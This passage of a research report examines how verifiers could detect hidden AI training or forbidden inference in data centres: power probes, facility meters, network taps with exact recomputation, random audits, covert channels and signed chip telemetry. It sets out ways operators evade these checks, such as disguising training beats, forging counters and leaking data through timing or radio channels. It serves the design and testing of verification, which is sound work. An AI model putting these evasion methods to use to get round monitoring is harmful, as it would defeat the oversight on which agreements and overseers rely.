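Kimpson's main remedy is for inspectors to record the reference in person and make sure the operator cannot train during that time. This repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because the inspectors have to know what a chip is doing before they have a reference to compare it with. It should be easier to solve for a few supervised sessions than for months of operation. Inspectors would need several sessions because signatures drift. When Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day, they flagged 29 percent of the text generation recorded on other days. Baker and colleagues suggest recording signatures on the verifier's own hardware instead. The operator could not interfere there, but the signatures would have to carry over from one chip to another,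 which neither experiment tested.

### Probes in a working data centre

The coils are cheap compared with the GPUs. Rahman's funding proposal on Manifund lists one at $150, so 10,000 would cost $1.5 million. Installation could be harder. In both experiments the GPU was a card with its own power cables, which a coil can easily enclose. Baker and colleagues write that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between each chip and its power supply. They estimate that a verifier who wants small margins of error may need a sensor for every AI chip in every data centre, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be much easier but less precise.

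Each side would also need safeguards against the other. The verifier needs sealed enclosures that reveal tampering, and inspections for hidden power cables and backup generators that bypass the sensors. The operator needs assurance that the sensors aren't being used to spy, because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the designs of neural networks and even users' text. Baker and colleagues propose simple, identical sensors whose design both sides examine, random samples that the operator may take apart, and strict limits on what data leaves the building. Analyzing the data on site would also reduce the amount to transmit, since each GPU produces about 35 gigabytes a day at Kimpson's recording rate.

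Because of these difficulties, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that real agreements will rarely allow a probe at every GPU. They studied a meter placed where electricity enters a rack or a whole facility. This meter would be much slower than the coil, but a large training run gives the facility's power draw a regular beat that a single GPU lacks. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate together, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange their results, drawing less. The beat speeds up and slows down as equipment heats up or falters, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a signal as its frequency changes.

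In simulations, the tracker found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme versions of one often evaded the tracker, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, they still caught 87 percent of those runs, with false alarms on about one in a thousand days of honest use. That disguise did not slow the chips down, but in a small experiment it made learning less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93 percent more computation.

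None of this power data came from a real data centre. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The tracker also responds to any load with a similar beat, including some large batches of ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings from other computers, partly because other power-hungry work would make facility-wide readings useless. If a facility smooths its demand on the electricity grid, the beat may never reach a meter at the entrance, and the verifier would have to place its meter closer to the chips.

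## The case for network records and recomputation

Counters, current probes and power meters measure how active the hardware is, not which model is running or what it was asked to do. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied power draw as a limit on hidden computation, had to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it. They leave that check to other methods, such as rerunning the work.

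Some researchers would build the whole system around that check. They want the verifier to have evidence of each workload in a form that the operator cannot change afterwards. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the fullest design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it as a working draft in 2026 to invite corrections. Nobody has built the system yet.

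### Why totals may not be enough

Cankaya starts from rules that rival governments might agree on. His examples include reporting every model during and after training, deploying only models on an approved list, and banning certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. He expects aggregate properties, such as the total computation behind a model or the split between training and inference, to reveal little about compliance with such rules.

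Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to detect. The arithmetic may be the same whether or not the purpose is allowed, as in Zhou and colleagues' ransomware example. He reasons that a system able to catch this violation would also catch unapproved models and hidden training.

Baker and colleagues similarly think workload classification could be valuable but is too coarse to fully achieve any of their four subgoals.

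The strength of this argument depends on what the agreement restricts. If it only limits the size of training runs, the verifier mainly needs to determine how much computation was used, which doesn't require a record of every customer's request. The records would still help show that the declared part of the total is genuine.

### From a request to an audit

The design relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. By giving the verifier a hash, the operator commits to the data without revealing it.

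Suppose a customer sends a question to the serving cluster.

1. The question enters through a cable with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing in both directions. The model's answer leaves through the same cable.
2. The tap calculates hashes of small groups of data packets. It does not interpret their contents, which keeps it simple and hard to attack.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the operator an identical copy. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
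4. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a manifest that states which hashes belong to which piece of work.
5. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
6. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the customer's question and compare the answers. Only a brief verdict leaves the sealed environment.

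If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the audit outright. If the recomputed answer differs from the recorded one, the declaration may be false or equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate.

The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They release a verdict only if their results match. Cankaya chose this arrangement because nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Rerunning a large model requires fast chips, which the verifier may not trust. A small trusted computer would therefore give such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so the chip could produce a matching answer only by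 doing the computation.

The sealed environment contains both the customer's question and the answer, so software there can also judge whether the use was forbidden. Cankaya suggests using AI models for this, though how well they resist manipulation is an open question. The verifier can also examine old records with new software, so a cheating operator risks being caught by tests developed later.

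Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He gives no cost estimate for the complete system.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's input and output

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) sets out a more detailed design for the tap. The design uses a gateway device for every connection between a data centre and the outside world, and is intended for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more.

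Network traffic can carry hidden messages outside its visible content, so the gateway rewrites the parts of each packet that the sender could otherwise choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the rewritten parts must be random to keep connections secure, but whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway uses a combination of the two.

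Cankaya and colleagues state that the gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, and does not directly prevent the work itself. An operator might still train a forbidden model inside, but would have trouble getting the weights out. This holds only if there is no other route out, such as a radio link or an unmonitored cable. They assume that physical monitoring will rule out such routes, but do not say how.

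The gateway is also untested. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built packet-rewriting devices that work at the higher speed, so engineering work can probably close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

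By one estimate, most of the remaining room for hidden messages is in the model's answers, because a verifier who reruns the model cannot yet reliably reproduce them exactly.

### Why the match has to be exact

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). The same model can therefore give slightly different results for the same question.

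A verifier who expects such differences has to accept results that are only nearly right. A dishonest operator could modify the software or process unreported requests along with the declared ones. This might change the declared results only slightly, and the operator could blame rounding.

Most of these differences are not random, as Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed at the machine-learning conference ICML. He ran standard inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs without any special settings. Repeated runs agreed in every bit as long as five things stayed the same:

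- the model of GPU;
- the exact weights;
- the way the software divided the work among GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the batch size.

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the operator would have to log one extra number per forward pass. The exceptions were some models with weights quantized to integers, and Cankaya traced the problem to routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

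*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports the same pattern for text-embedding models used for search. Their outputs shifted slightly with batch size and hardware, but were identical across repeated runs when neither changed.

The verifier does not need the same GPU to check a result. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. He tested it on a language model with 4 billion weights. For one of the two main parts of a layer, its output exactly matched that of four types of GPU. For the other part, attention, it reproduced all 71 million values he compared at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens.

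With exact matching, rounding errors are evidence of the hardware and software that produced an answer. This evidence is incomplete because some changes in batch size had no effect on the results. Some companies also use software designed to give the same result at every batch size, so their answers contain no information about batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

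### Checking 300 records

Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share *f* of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest record, so the probability that all *n* do is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

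1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of drawing no false ones is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, so the verifier catches the operator about 95.1 percent of the time. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks are as effective for a billion records as for a million.

Rarer cheating requires more checks. If only 0.1 percent of the records are false, the verifier has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one with 300 checks and needs about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent. It could spread the 3,000 checks over ten days if the cheating continued at the same rate.

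Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic for 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token would occupy about three server CPUs, and that imitating the GPU's rounding would multiply that by at least ten. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the overhead of emulating AI chips much higher, at around 10,000 times. The two figures may have different baselines, and Cankaya has not optimised his program for speed. If emulation proves too slow, the verifier could rerun the work on the same kind of GPU in the sealed environment.

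Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. One system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. From this, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. But these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

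The sampling formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. Honest records must also pass. If one honest record in 1,000 failed because of a glitch, an honest operator would face a false accusation in about 26 percent of 300-record audits. Cankaya argues that audits will lose much of their deterrent effect if operators can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that the agreement will collapse if verifiers treat every mismatch as a violation. He wants the two sides to identify typical errors in advance and agree on how to investigate them.

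### Objections to the design

One objection is that exact recomputation restricts an operator's entire software stack. Earlier software that gave identical results at every batch size reduced throughput by about 20 percent. Cankaya replies that logging the batch size avoids this slowdown, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports little overhead from newer software of this kind. This is a good answer for inference on NVIDIA GPUs, but the operator would still have to keep a precise record of its software, because even a routine update can change a model's internal values. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, a newer version of NVIDIA's software changed them by 1 to 5 percent.

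Training is harder to check by recomputation. The backward pass often uses routines that add numbers in order of arrival, and Cankaya did not test it, though he notes that developers of leading models already prefer reproducible alternatives. The records are also much larger, because the weights change at every step. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), a straightforward record of every step would be prohibitively long and slow to check, so its design stores compact fingerprints instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a system that records parts of a fine-tuning run and later repeats a sample of them. The system adds 11 to 36 percent overhead to training and, for a model with 14 billion weights, stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

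A more basic objection is that a tap at the edge of a data centre records nothing about work that stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between servers, where chips that train together exchange results. According to Baker and colleagues, one tap inside a cluster would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to take random samples or process the data immediately. The verifier would then have to establish from the traffic that the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Tapping the fastest links, which connect chips directly, would require new hardware.

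Cankaya also proposes memory challenges, in which the verifier asks a machine for randomly chosen pieces of the data it is supposed to hold and sets a deadline too short for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. If declared data fills the memory, little room remains for a secret model. He treats these challenges as an optional addition, and to his knowledge nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

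Cankaya and colleagues concede that the gateway needs a separate check on how much the chips are used. Power meters and performance counters could provide this check, so records of individual workloads would probably supplement activity readings rather than replace them.

Finally, like counters, the design does not cover chips that the operator never enrolled, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave out of scope. Baker and colleagues would address it by tracking chips from factory to destruction and inspecting random samples.

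### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in a six-layer scheme. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify an agreement by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Evidence | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chips | Signed certificates of the code and data a chip used | Clearest view of the chip's work | Flaws in the chips and distrust of their makers |
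| 2. Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power, together with recomputation | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, and needs separate trusted computers |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple and nearly ready | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
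| 5. Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| 6. National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | May work without cooperation | Hard for third parties to check |

Cankaya's design combines the taps of layer 2 with the recomputation of layer 3. The three technical layers still need substantial research, but the other three could start with little preparation because large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each list between 287 and 1,254 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of potential witnesses may shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

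Built-in monitoring, the first layer, relies on signed certificates instead of counter telemetry. Classifying workloads from coarse readings is a supplementary check outside the six layers, like satellite images and financial audits. Performance counters have a small part in layer 3, where they could count the operations in a declared program while the verifier reruns it on secure hardware. Baker and colleagues add in a footnote that a verifier who trusted the counters on the operator's chips would not need outside sensors to estimate how much computing took place.

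## Whether the CPU evasion results carry over to accelerators

The main published evidence against counter-based detection comes from CPUs, where attacks have evaded detectors that seemed almost perfect in their first tests. Those attacks steal information, whereas a verifier of AI computing is looking for a large amount of undeclared work on accelerators. Some of the CPU results are specific to cache attacks and have little bearing on a hidden training run. Others concern how people build and test detectors, and similar problems have already turned up on GPUs.

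### Small thefts and large computations

A cache attack can do serious harm with very little computation. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and an attacker who obtains it has succeeded, however little the attack disturbed the processor. Because the disturbance is a by-product, an attack could work without the cache misses that detectors looked for, as Gruss and colleagues showed in 2015.

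A training run can't shrink in this way, because its purpose is the computation itself. It needs sustained arithmetic, keeps weights and gradients in memory, and draws power throughout. On thousands of chips the effect is very large. Kimpson and colleagues simulated data centres with a model of training based on published measurements, and found that power falls by about 30 percent each time the chips pause to exchange results. People who run data centres and electricity grids already treat these swings as an engineering problem. An attack that leaves almost no trace in one kind of CPU counter is therefore poor evidence that an operator could hide heavy computation from a whole set of readings.

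This difference helps the verifier most when the chips are supposed to be idle. A cluster that serves a popular model also does a great deal of arithmetic, so the verifier has to recognise training by its pattern, which is easier to change than the total amount of arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues also tried two simpler tests that looked for a beat at one fixed frequency, and a disguise that did not slow training hid 88 percent of five-minute periods from both. The tests relied on a regularity that training usually has but doesn't need, much as the early cache-attack detectors relied on cache misses. The tracker that follows a changing beat did better, although extreme versions of the disguise often evaded it too.

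### Weaknesses that GPU detectors share

Detectors on both CPUs and accelerators do well on disguises they were trained on and worse on new ones. Rahman and Tajdari found this on GPUs, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. A verifier can prepare for new models by recording telemetry from more models, but it can't record a disguise it hasn't thought of.

Tests against evasion are more common in the GPU research. Only eight of the 48 CPU papers reviewed in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* tested any modified attack, whereas Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson all recorded disguised training. Their opponents were still fairly weak:

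- Kimpson fixed his disguises in advance.
- Gargiulo and Kulp describe their four disguises as initial insights, not a comprehensive evaluation.
- In the data-centre simulations, the operator knows the detector and its threshold, but Kimpson and colleagues tried each disguise separately and never in combination.
- Rahman and Tajdari ran only one round in which the evader could study the detector. They don't know whether more such rounds would make the detector harder to beat in general, or whether an evader with that access would always win.

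In all four studies, the people who built the detector also chose the disguises it was tested against. Several CPU detectors looked much worse when outsiders tested them, so independent attempts to defeat the GPU detectors would be more useful than another high score from their designers.

Noisy and contaminated readings are a problem on GPUs too. Almusaddar and colleagues report that when a GPU runs several kernels at once, the kernels' counts may overlap, which makes it hard to tell which kernel caused which event. NVIDIA's software also prevents some events from being counted at the same time. In the same study, a data-compression program that yielded fewer than 50 readings per kernel had a false-positive rate of 12 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent for most of the other programs.

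External sensors avoid the counters but have their own measurement problems. Kimpson's equipment did not filter out very fast variations in the current, which can then appear in a recording as false slow ones. During training, this stray signal made up at most 0.32 percent of the variance in the recorded band. When the GPU was idle and drew little current, it could have been up to 13 times as large as everything else in the band. Idle recordings helped to set his alarm threshold, so a different digitiser might have changed the results. Idle recordings also varied from day to day. On the day used to set the threshold, 9 percent of idle windows exceeded it, compared with 0.1 percent the day before. If he had swapped the two days, he would probably have found more false alarms.

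Such errors matter less when the signal is large. A few percent of noise won't hide thousands of chips pausing together every second, but it could easily hide a slight change in one chip's workload.

The sampling interval affects detection on both kinds of hardware, but in opposite directions. Kosasih's CPU detector missed many more attacks when it read the counters more often, whereas a power meter at a data centre can miss training if it takes readings too rarely. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker found nearly all undisguised training with two readings a second, 33 percent with one, and no more than expected by chance with one every two seconds. Training has a cycle of about a second, so a meter that takes one reading a second may catch the same point each time and fail to show the cycle. Averaging each reading over a full second hurt detection similarly, even when the meter took 20 readings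 a second.

Rahman and Tajdari's detector works with about one reading a second, the only rate they tested. It presumably depends on patterns slower than the training cycle, so an interval that works for it may be useless for another detector. They recommend measuring how much their detector would improve with more frequent readings.

### An operator who controls the machine

CPU detectors are usually designed to monitor an untrusted program from a trusted machine. Carnà and colleagues' detector, for example, does this from inside the operating system. Almusaddar and colleagues make a similar assumption about trust on GPUs, and a cloud company that monitors a tenant is in much the same position.

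In most of the CPU studies, the defender controls the machine being monitored, but an international verifier may not. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that on current commercial GPUs a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Most of the CPU results may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to what a verifier could detect on accelerators.

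Even if the readings are genuine, the operator has more freedom than a cache attacker, who has to work beside a victim's program and can't decide what it does or when. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the operator controls which jobs run, when they run, what else shares the facility, and how electricity reaches the chips. It can choose the honest work as well as the hidden work. Rahman and Tajdari expect disguises designed for a tenant to work reasonably well for an operator, and vice versa, because both have to supply the same energy for training.

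The verifier has more time than a CPU detector, though. A cache attack may be over before anyone can respond, while a large training run lasts for weeks, and the verifier can benefit from detecting it at any point. Against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the tracker flagged 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours, and 87 percent within a day. In nearly all the remaining runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer observation with the same test would not have exposed them.

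### Small fine-tuning runs and extra inference

The large physical demands of training are the best reason to doubt that the CPU evasion results carry over to accelerators, but smaller runs make smaller demands. On a single A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw by only a few watts, or 0.4 percent. The deep power swings at a large facility come from many chips pausing together, which a run on one chip doesn't require. Without those swings, a verifier loses the easiest way to detect training on a single GPU, though other features can still reveal it.

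Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model's weights, is the best-studied case. Researchers detect it well when nobody disguises it, but a disguised version was the hardest case in two studies, one by Rahman and Tajdari and the other by Gargiulo and Kulp. The table lists the published results for several kinds of light covert work.

| Covert work | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
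| Undisguised light fine-tuning | One GPU, current probe | Kimpson's check flagged all of it |
| Disguised light fine-tuning, new to the detector | Management telemetry | Rahman and Tajdari caught 43% |
| Disguised light fine-tuning, new to the detector | One GPU, current probe | Gargiulo and Kulp caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with a rule designed for this disguise |
| Short bursts of training within declared inference | One GPU, current probe | Kimpson's check caught all 188, the shortest about five seconds long |
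| Small training runs in a large facility | Simulated facility power | Kimpson and colleagues treated them as permitted background |
| An undeclared kind of inference | One GPU, current probe | Kimpson's check flagged all prompt reading when he left it out of the declared work |
| More of the declared kind of inference | None in these four studies | – |

These results are less consistent than those for large runs. Kimpson's perfect scores don't cover the disguise that worked best in the other two studies. The facility-level result also depends on what the tracker was set to detect. Kimpson and colleagues set its threshold with four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background, which together used a tenth of peak computing power, so that such runs would not trigger alarms. The tracker still found the main run every time when they reduced it to a fifth of the load. But if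 an agreement permits some training, the tracker can't determine which run a beat belongs to or how large that run is. Estimating the size would require the total energy, and Kimpson and colleagues found in a separate study of covert computation that power readings alone limit hidden work only weakly.

Extra inference may be even harder to detect. If the operator uses the declared model to answer undeclared requests, the chips do more of the work that the verifier already accepts. Neither a training detector nor a check for unfamiliar activity would flag this. The verifier would have to rely on compute accounting, which needs a trustworthy count of declared requests.

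How much the CPU results matter depends on the agreement. They are a weak objection if it limits only very large training runs, because a small fine-tuning job wouldn't violate it. They are a much stronger warning if it prohibits particular uses of a model, or fine-tuning that gives the model a prohibited ability, because a small amount of computation may then be enough for a violation.

### Timing channels on GPUs

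Researchers have demonstrated timing side channels and covert channels, like those known from CPU caches, within single GPUs, between GPUs, and through the links that connect them. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists two covert channels on a single GPU, one at 81,000 bits per second and another at 24 million, and one between two GPUs at 4 million bytes per second. The work on two GPUs also included a side channel that revealed the number of neurons in another program's neural network.

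*NVBleed* (2025) describes two covert channels over NVLink. One uses timing and the other uses NVLink's performance counters. Leaks like the second lead administrators to block ordinary users from reading GPU counters.

Restricting access to performance counters doesn't stop all information from leaking between GPU users. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who rent separate GPUs in one server. The GPUs have their own processors and memory but share the server's main memory, so one customer's activity there can affect the timing of another's. With the counters closed to ordinary users, two cooperating programs could still communicate at 20 bits per second with almost no errors. An observer could also estimate the length of a language model's answers and sometimes tell whether the model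 had refused a request.

These attacks had limits. The complete method for observing a language model worked on only about two thirds of newly started copies, and a production-style serving system did not leak measurably when its traffic came in bursts. When customers were assigned to separate memory controllers, the attacker did no better than guessing.

The results confirm that timing leaks also occur outside CPUs. But they concern hidden communication, which needs very little work from the sender, so they don't show that anyone can hide a training run.

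### How much hidden communication a verifier could tolerate

Hidden communication still matters to a verifier who relies on network taps, since an operator could try to send data around them. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how much hidden communication a verifier could accept. The paper considers a data centre owned by a state that may have hidden transmitters inside its own servers. These could send data through routes such as radio, sound, power cables and cooling water.

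MIRI's figure is a few thousand bits per second. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data much faster than that. Sharing inference between separate groups of chips would also be nearly useless at this rate, especially if the verifier regularly wiped their memory. A finished model with 70 billion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 560 billion bits and would take about three and a half years to transfer out at 5,000 bits per second.

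The verifier accepts some leakage because preventing all of it would be much more expensive. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of a channel as

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in cycles per second, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The rate reaches zero only if the signal disappears completely, but it becomes small when the noise is much stronger than the signal. To keep a band one billion cycles wide below 1,000 bits per second, the verifier would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

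That is demanding but not unrealistic. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion over a wide range of frequencies, although enclosures for AI racks would also need openings for air, power and cables. The verifier could add its own noise and listen for signals that shouldn't be there. It could largely ignore heat and slowly changing magnetic fields, which are hard to block but can carry very little data.

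MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Inspections could be expensive because taking apart ten racks would disassemble or destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars.

The argument also depends on what the operator has to lose. In ordinary computer security, the attacker may need to succeed only once. MIRI assumes an operator that has agreed to monitoring and will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, because being caught once would defeat it. Extra layers of detection make cheating less attractive to such an operator, even if no layer is perfect. They would not deter a government that was ready to abandon the agreement. MIRI's conclusions come from a three-week research sprint, and it expects governments would want to build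 and attack a prototype before relying on such a system.

The GPU channels in the survey are all much faster than this limit, but they connect programs on the same chip or neighbouring chips. MIRI's limit applies at the boundary of a monitored group, and everything inside an eight-rack group can communicate freely. The limit makes it harder to combine many groups for a large covert run or to move the resulting model out. It does much less to hinder work that fits inside one group, which the verifier would still have to detect from the tapped traffic or the chips' activity. It also would not protect short secrets, which can leak out at a far lower rate.

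### Other chips, and a direct test

All the GPU detection experiments described so far used NVIDIA hardware, not accelerators designed by AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon. Some comparable readings are available on other chips. For example, AMD provides performance counters through its own programming interface, according to Almusaddar and colleagues. But these counters may not distinguish training from inference as well as NVIDIA's do, and disguises that fail on NVIDIA's chips might work on others. The parties to an agreement that included China would have to settle both questions for Huawei's chips before relying on the published detection rates.

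There is some evidence that accelerators other than GPUs also leak information through side channels. *GATEBLEED* (2025) presents an attack on AI that exploits how an accelerator built into a processor core switches off parts of itself to save power. Like the other timing attacks, though, it is meant to steal information.

Researchers have only partly tested whether results from CPUs carry over to accelerators. Almusaddar and colleagues adapted a detection method for GPUs that others had tried mainly on simple CPUs and small embedded systems, in which a monitor compares a program with a trusted recording. They had to divide each recording into short pieces because thousands of simultaneous threads and changing schedules made a single reference unreliable. Their work shows that the detection method can move to GPUs with substantial changes, but it doesn't test whether the evasion results also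 carry over. Testing that would require running comparable detectors and disguises on both kinds of hardware and measuring how much useful work the evader could still do. None of the CPU and GPU studies discussed above made that comparison.

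## Whether the verifier can trust readings from the operator's chips

The detection rates for management telemetry all assume that the readings describe what the GPU was doing at the time. An operator who controls the software between the chip and the verifier could replace the readings without disguising the workload. If the verifier receives readings from permitted inference while the GPU trains a model, a classifier will correctly label them as inference but miss the training.

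A better classifier doesn't help, because readings from permitted work contain no trace of the training. A detector flags them only at its false-positive rate, which is about 3 percent of windows for Rahman and Tajdari's detector and would be zero for a perfect one. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that researchers should concentrate on protecting the readings.

A cloud company monitoring a tenant mostly avoids this problem because it reads the counters from a host system that the tenant doesn't control. The tenant could still split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each company has trustworthy readings for only part of the run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators could detect a split run, provided every company can reliably classify the work on its own GPUs. The regulator would also have to trust the companies.

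When the operator is the suspect, the verifier cannot rely on the host system, because the operator owns it. The verifier needs either its own instrument, such as a probe around the power cable, or some protection inside the hardware.

### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari list three things that hardware would have to guarantee before a verifier could use their detector against an operator:

1. The monitoring program reads the counters by a route that the operator cannot tamper with. This route could run through an isolated area of the GPU, or through firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that secure boot has checked.
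2. A key held in the hardware signs the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. Each signed message also has to include a fresh random number, called a nonce, which prevents the operator from sending an old message again.
3. The hardware attests which monitoring software is running, including the classifier and the code that calculates its features. Otherwise, the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

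A verifier needs all three, because each protects a different stage. For example, a chip can put a valid signature on a false reading. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the small cryptographic modules that hold a chip's keys. If the data entering a module is corrupt, nobody can trust the output, even if the module works perfectly.

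Their report, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, also explains how the signing would work. The chip generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret, and uses it to sign measurements. The verifier receives the public key in advance and uses it to check that a signature came from that chip. The scheme fails if the owner can extract the private key, because the owner could then sign any reading.

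### What current chips provide

The third guarantee is the closest to existing technology. Many devices already use secure boot to check their firmware. In *Part II* of a three-part report on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending this idea to AI training. Hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software and data that the machine loads, and an auditor can compare that record with the developer's logs.

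This kind of record is evidence about the work it covers, but it doesn't prevent the operator from running other software without a record. It also depends on confidential computing, and in April 2025 NVIDIA's version of that was an early release that worked on only one server at a time.

The second guarantee is partly in place, since current chips can hold keys and sign statements about their software. It also requires signing a continuous stream of activity readings. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use.

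The first guarantee seems furthest from existing products. Users can reset ordinary performance counters, so O'Gara and colleagues propose "secure meters" for quantities such as arithmetic operations, memory transfers and the use of tensor units. An operator could reset these meters only under agreed conditions.

Even a simple running total raises engineering problems. The meter has to keep the total when the chip loses power, but the flash memory that could store it is slow and wears out if written to too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough energy for a final save if the power fails. The chip also has to protect the total on its way from the meter to the component that signs it.

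A more basic difficulty is that the operator keeps the chips in its own building. Current protections mostly rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that shields a program and its data from other software on the machine. Cloud companies use TEEs to assure customers that the cloud company cannot read their data. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the physical security of current TEEs is not designed for an untrusted operator that has the hardware to itself.

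Monfared and colleagues are more pessimistic. They list repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and recent low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model.

The protection a verifier needs depends partly on whether the operator minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend heavily and don't care who knows. A government that has signed an agreement and wants to appear compliant is in the second group. Against such an operator, hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering may be enough, even if it cannot prevent it.

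### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

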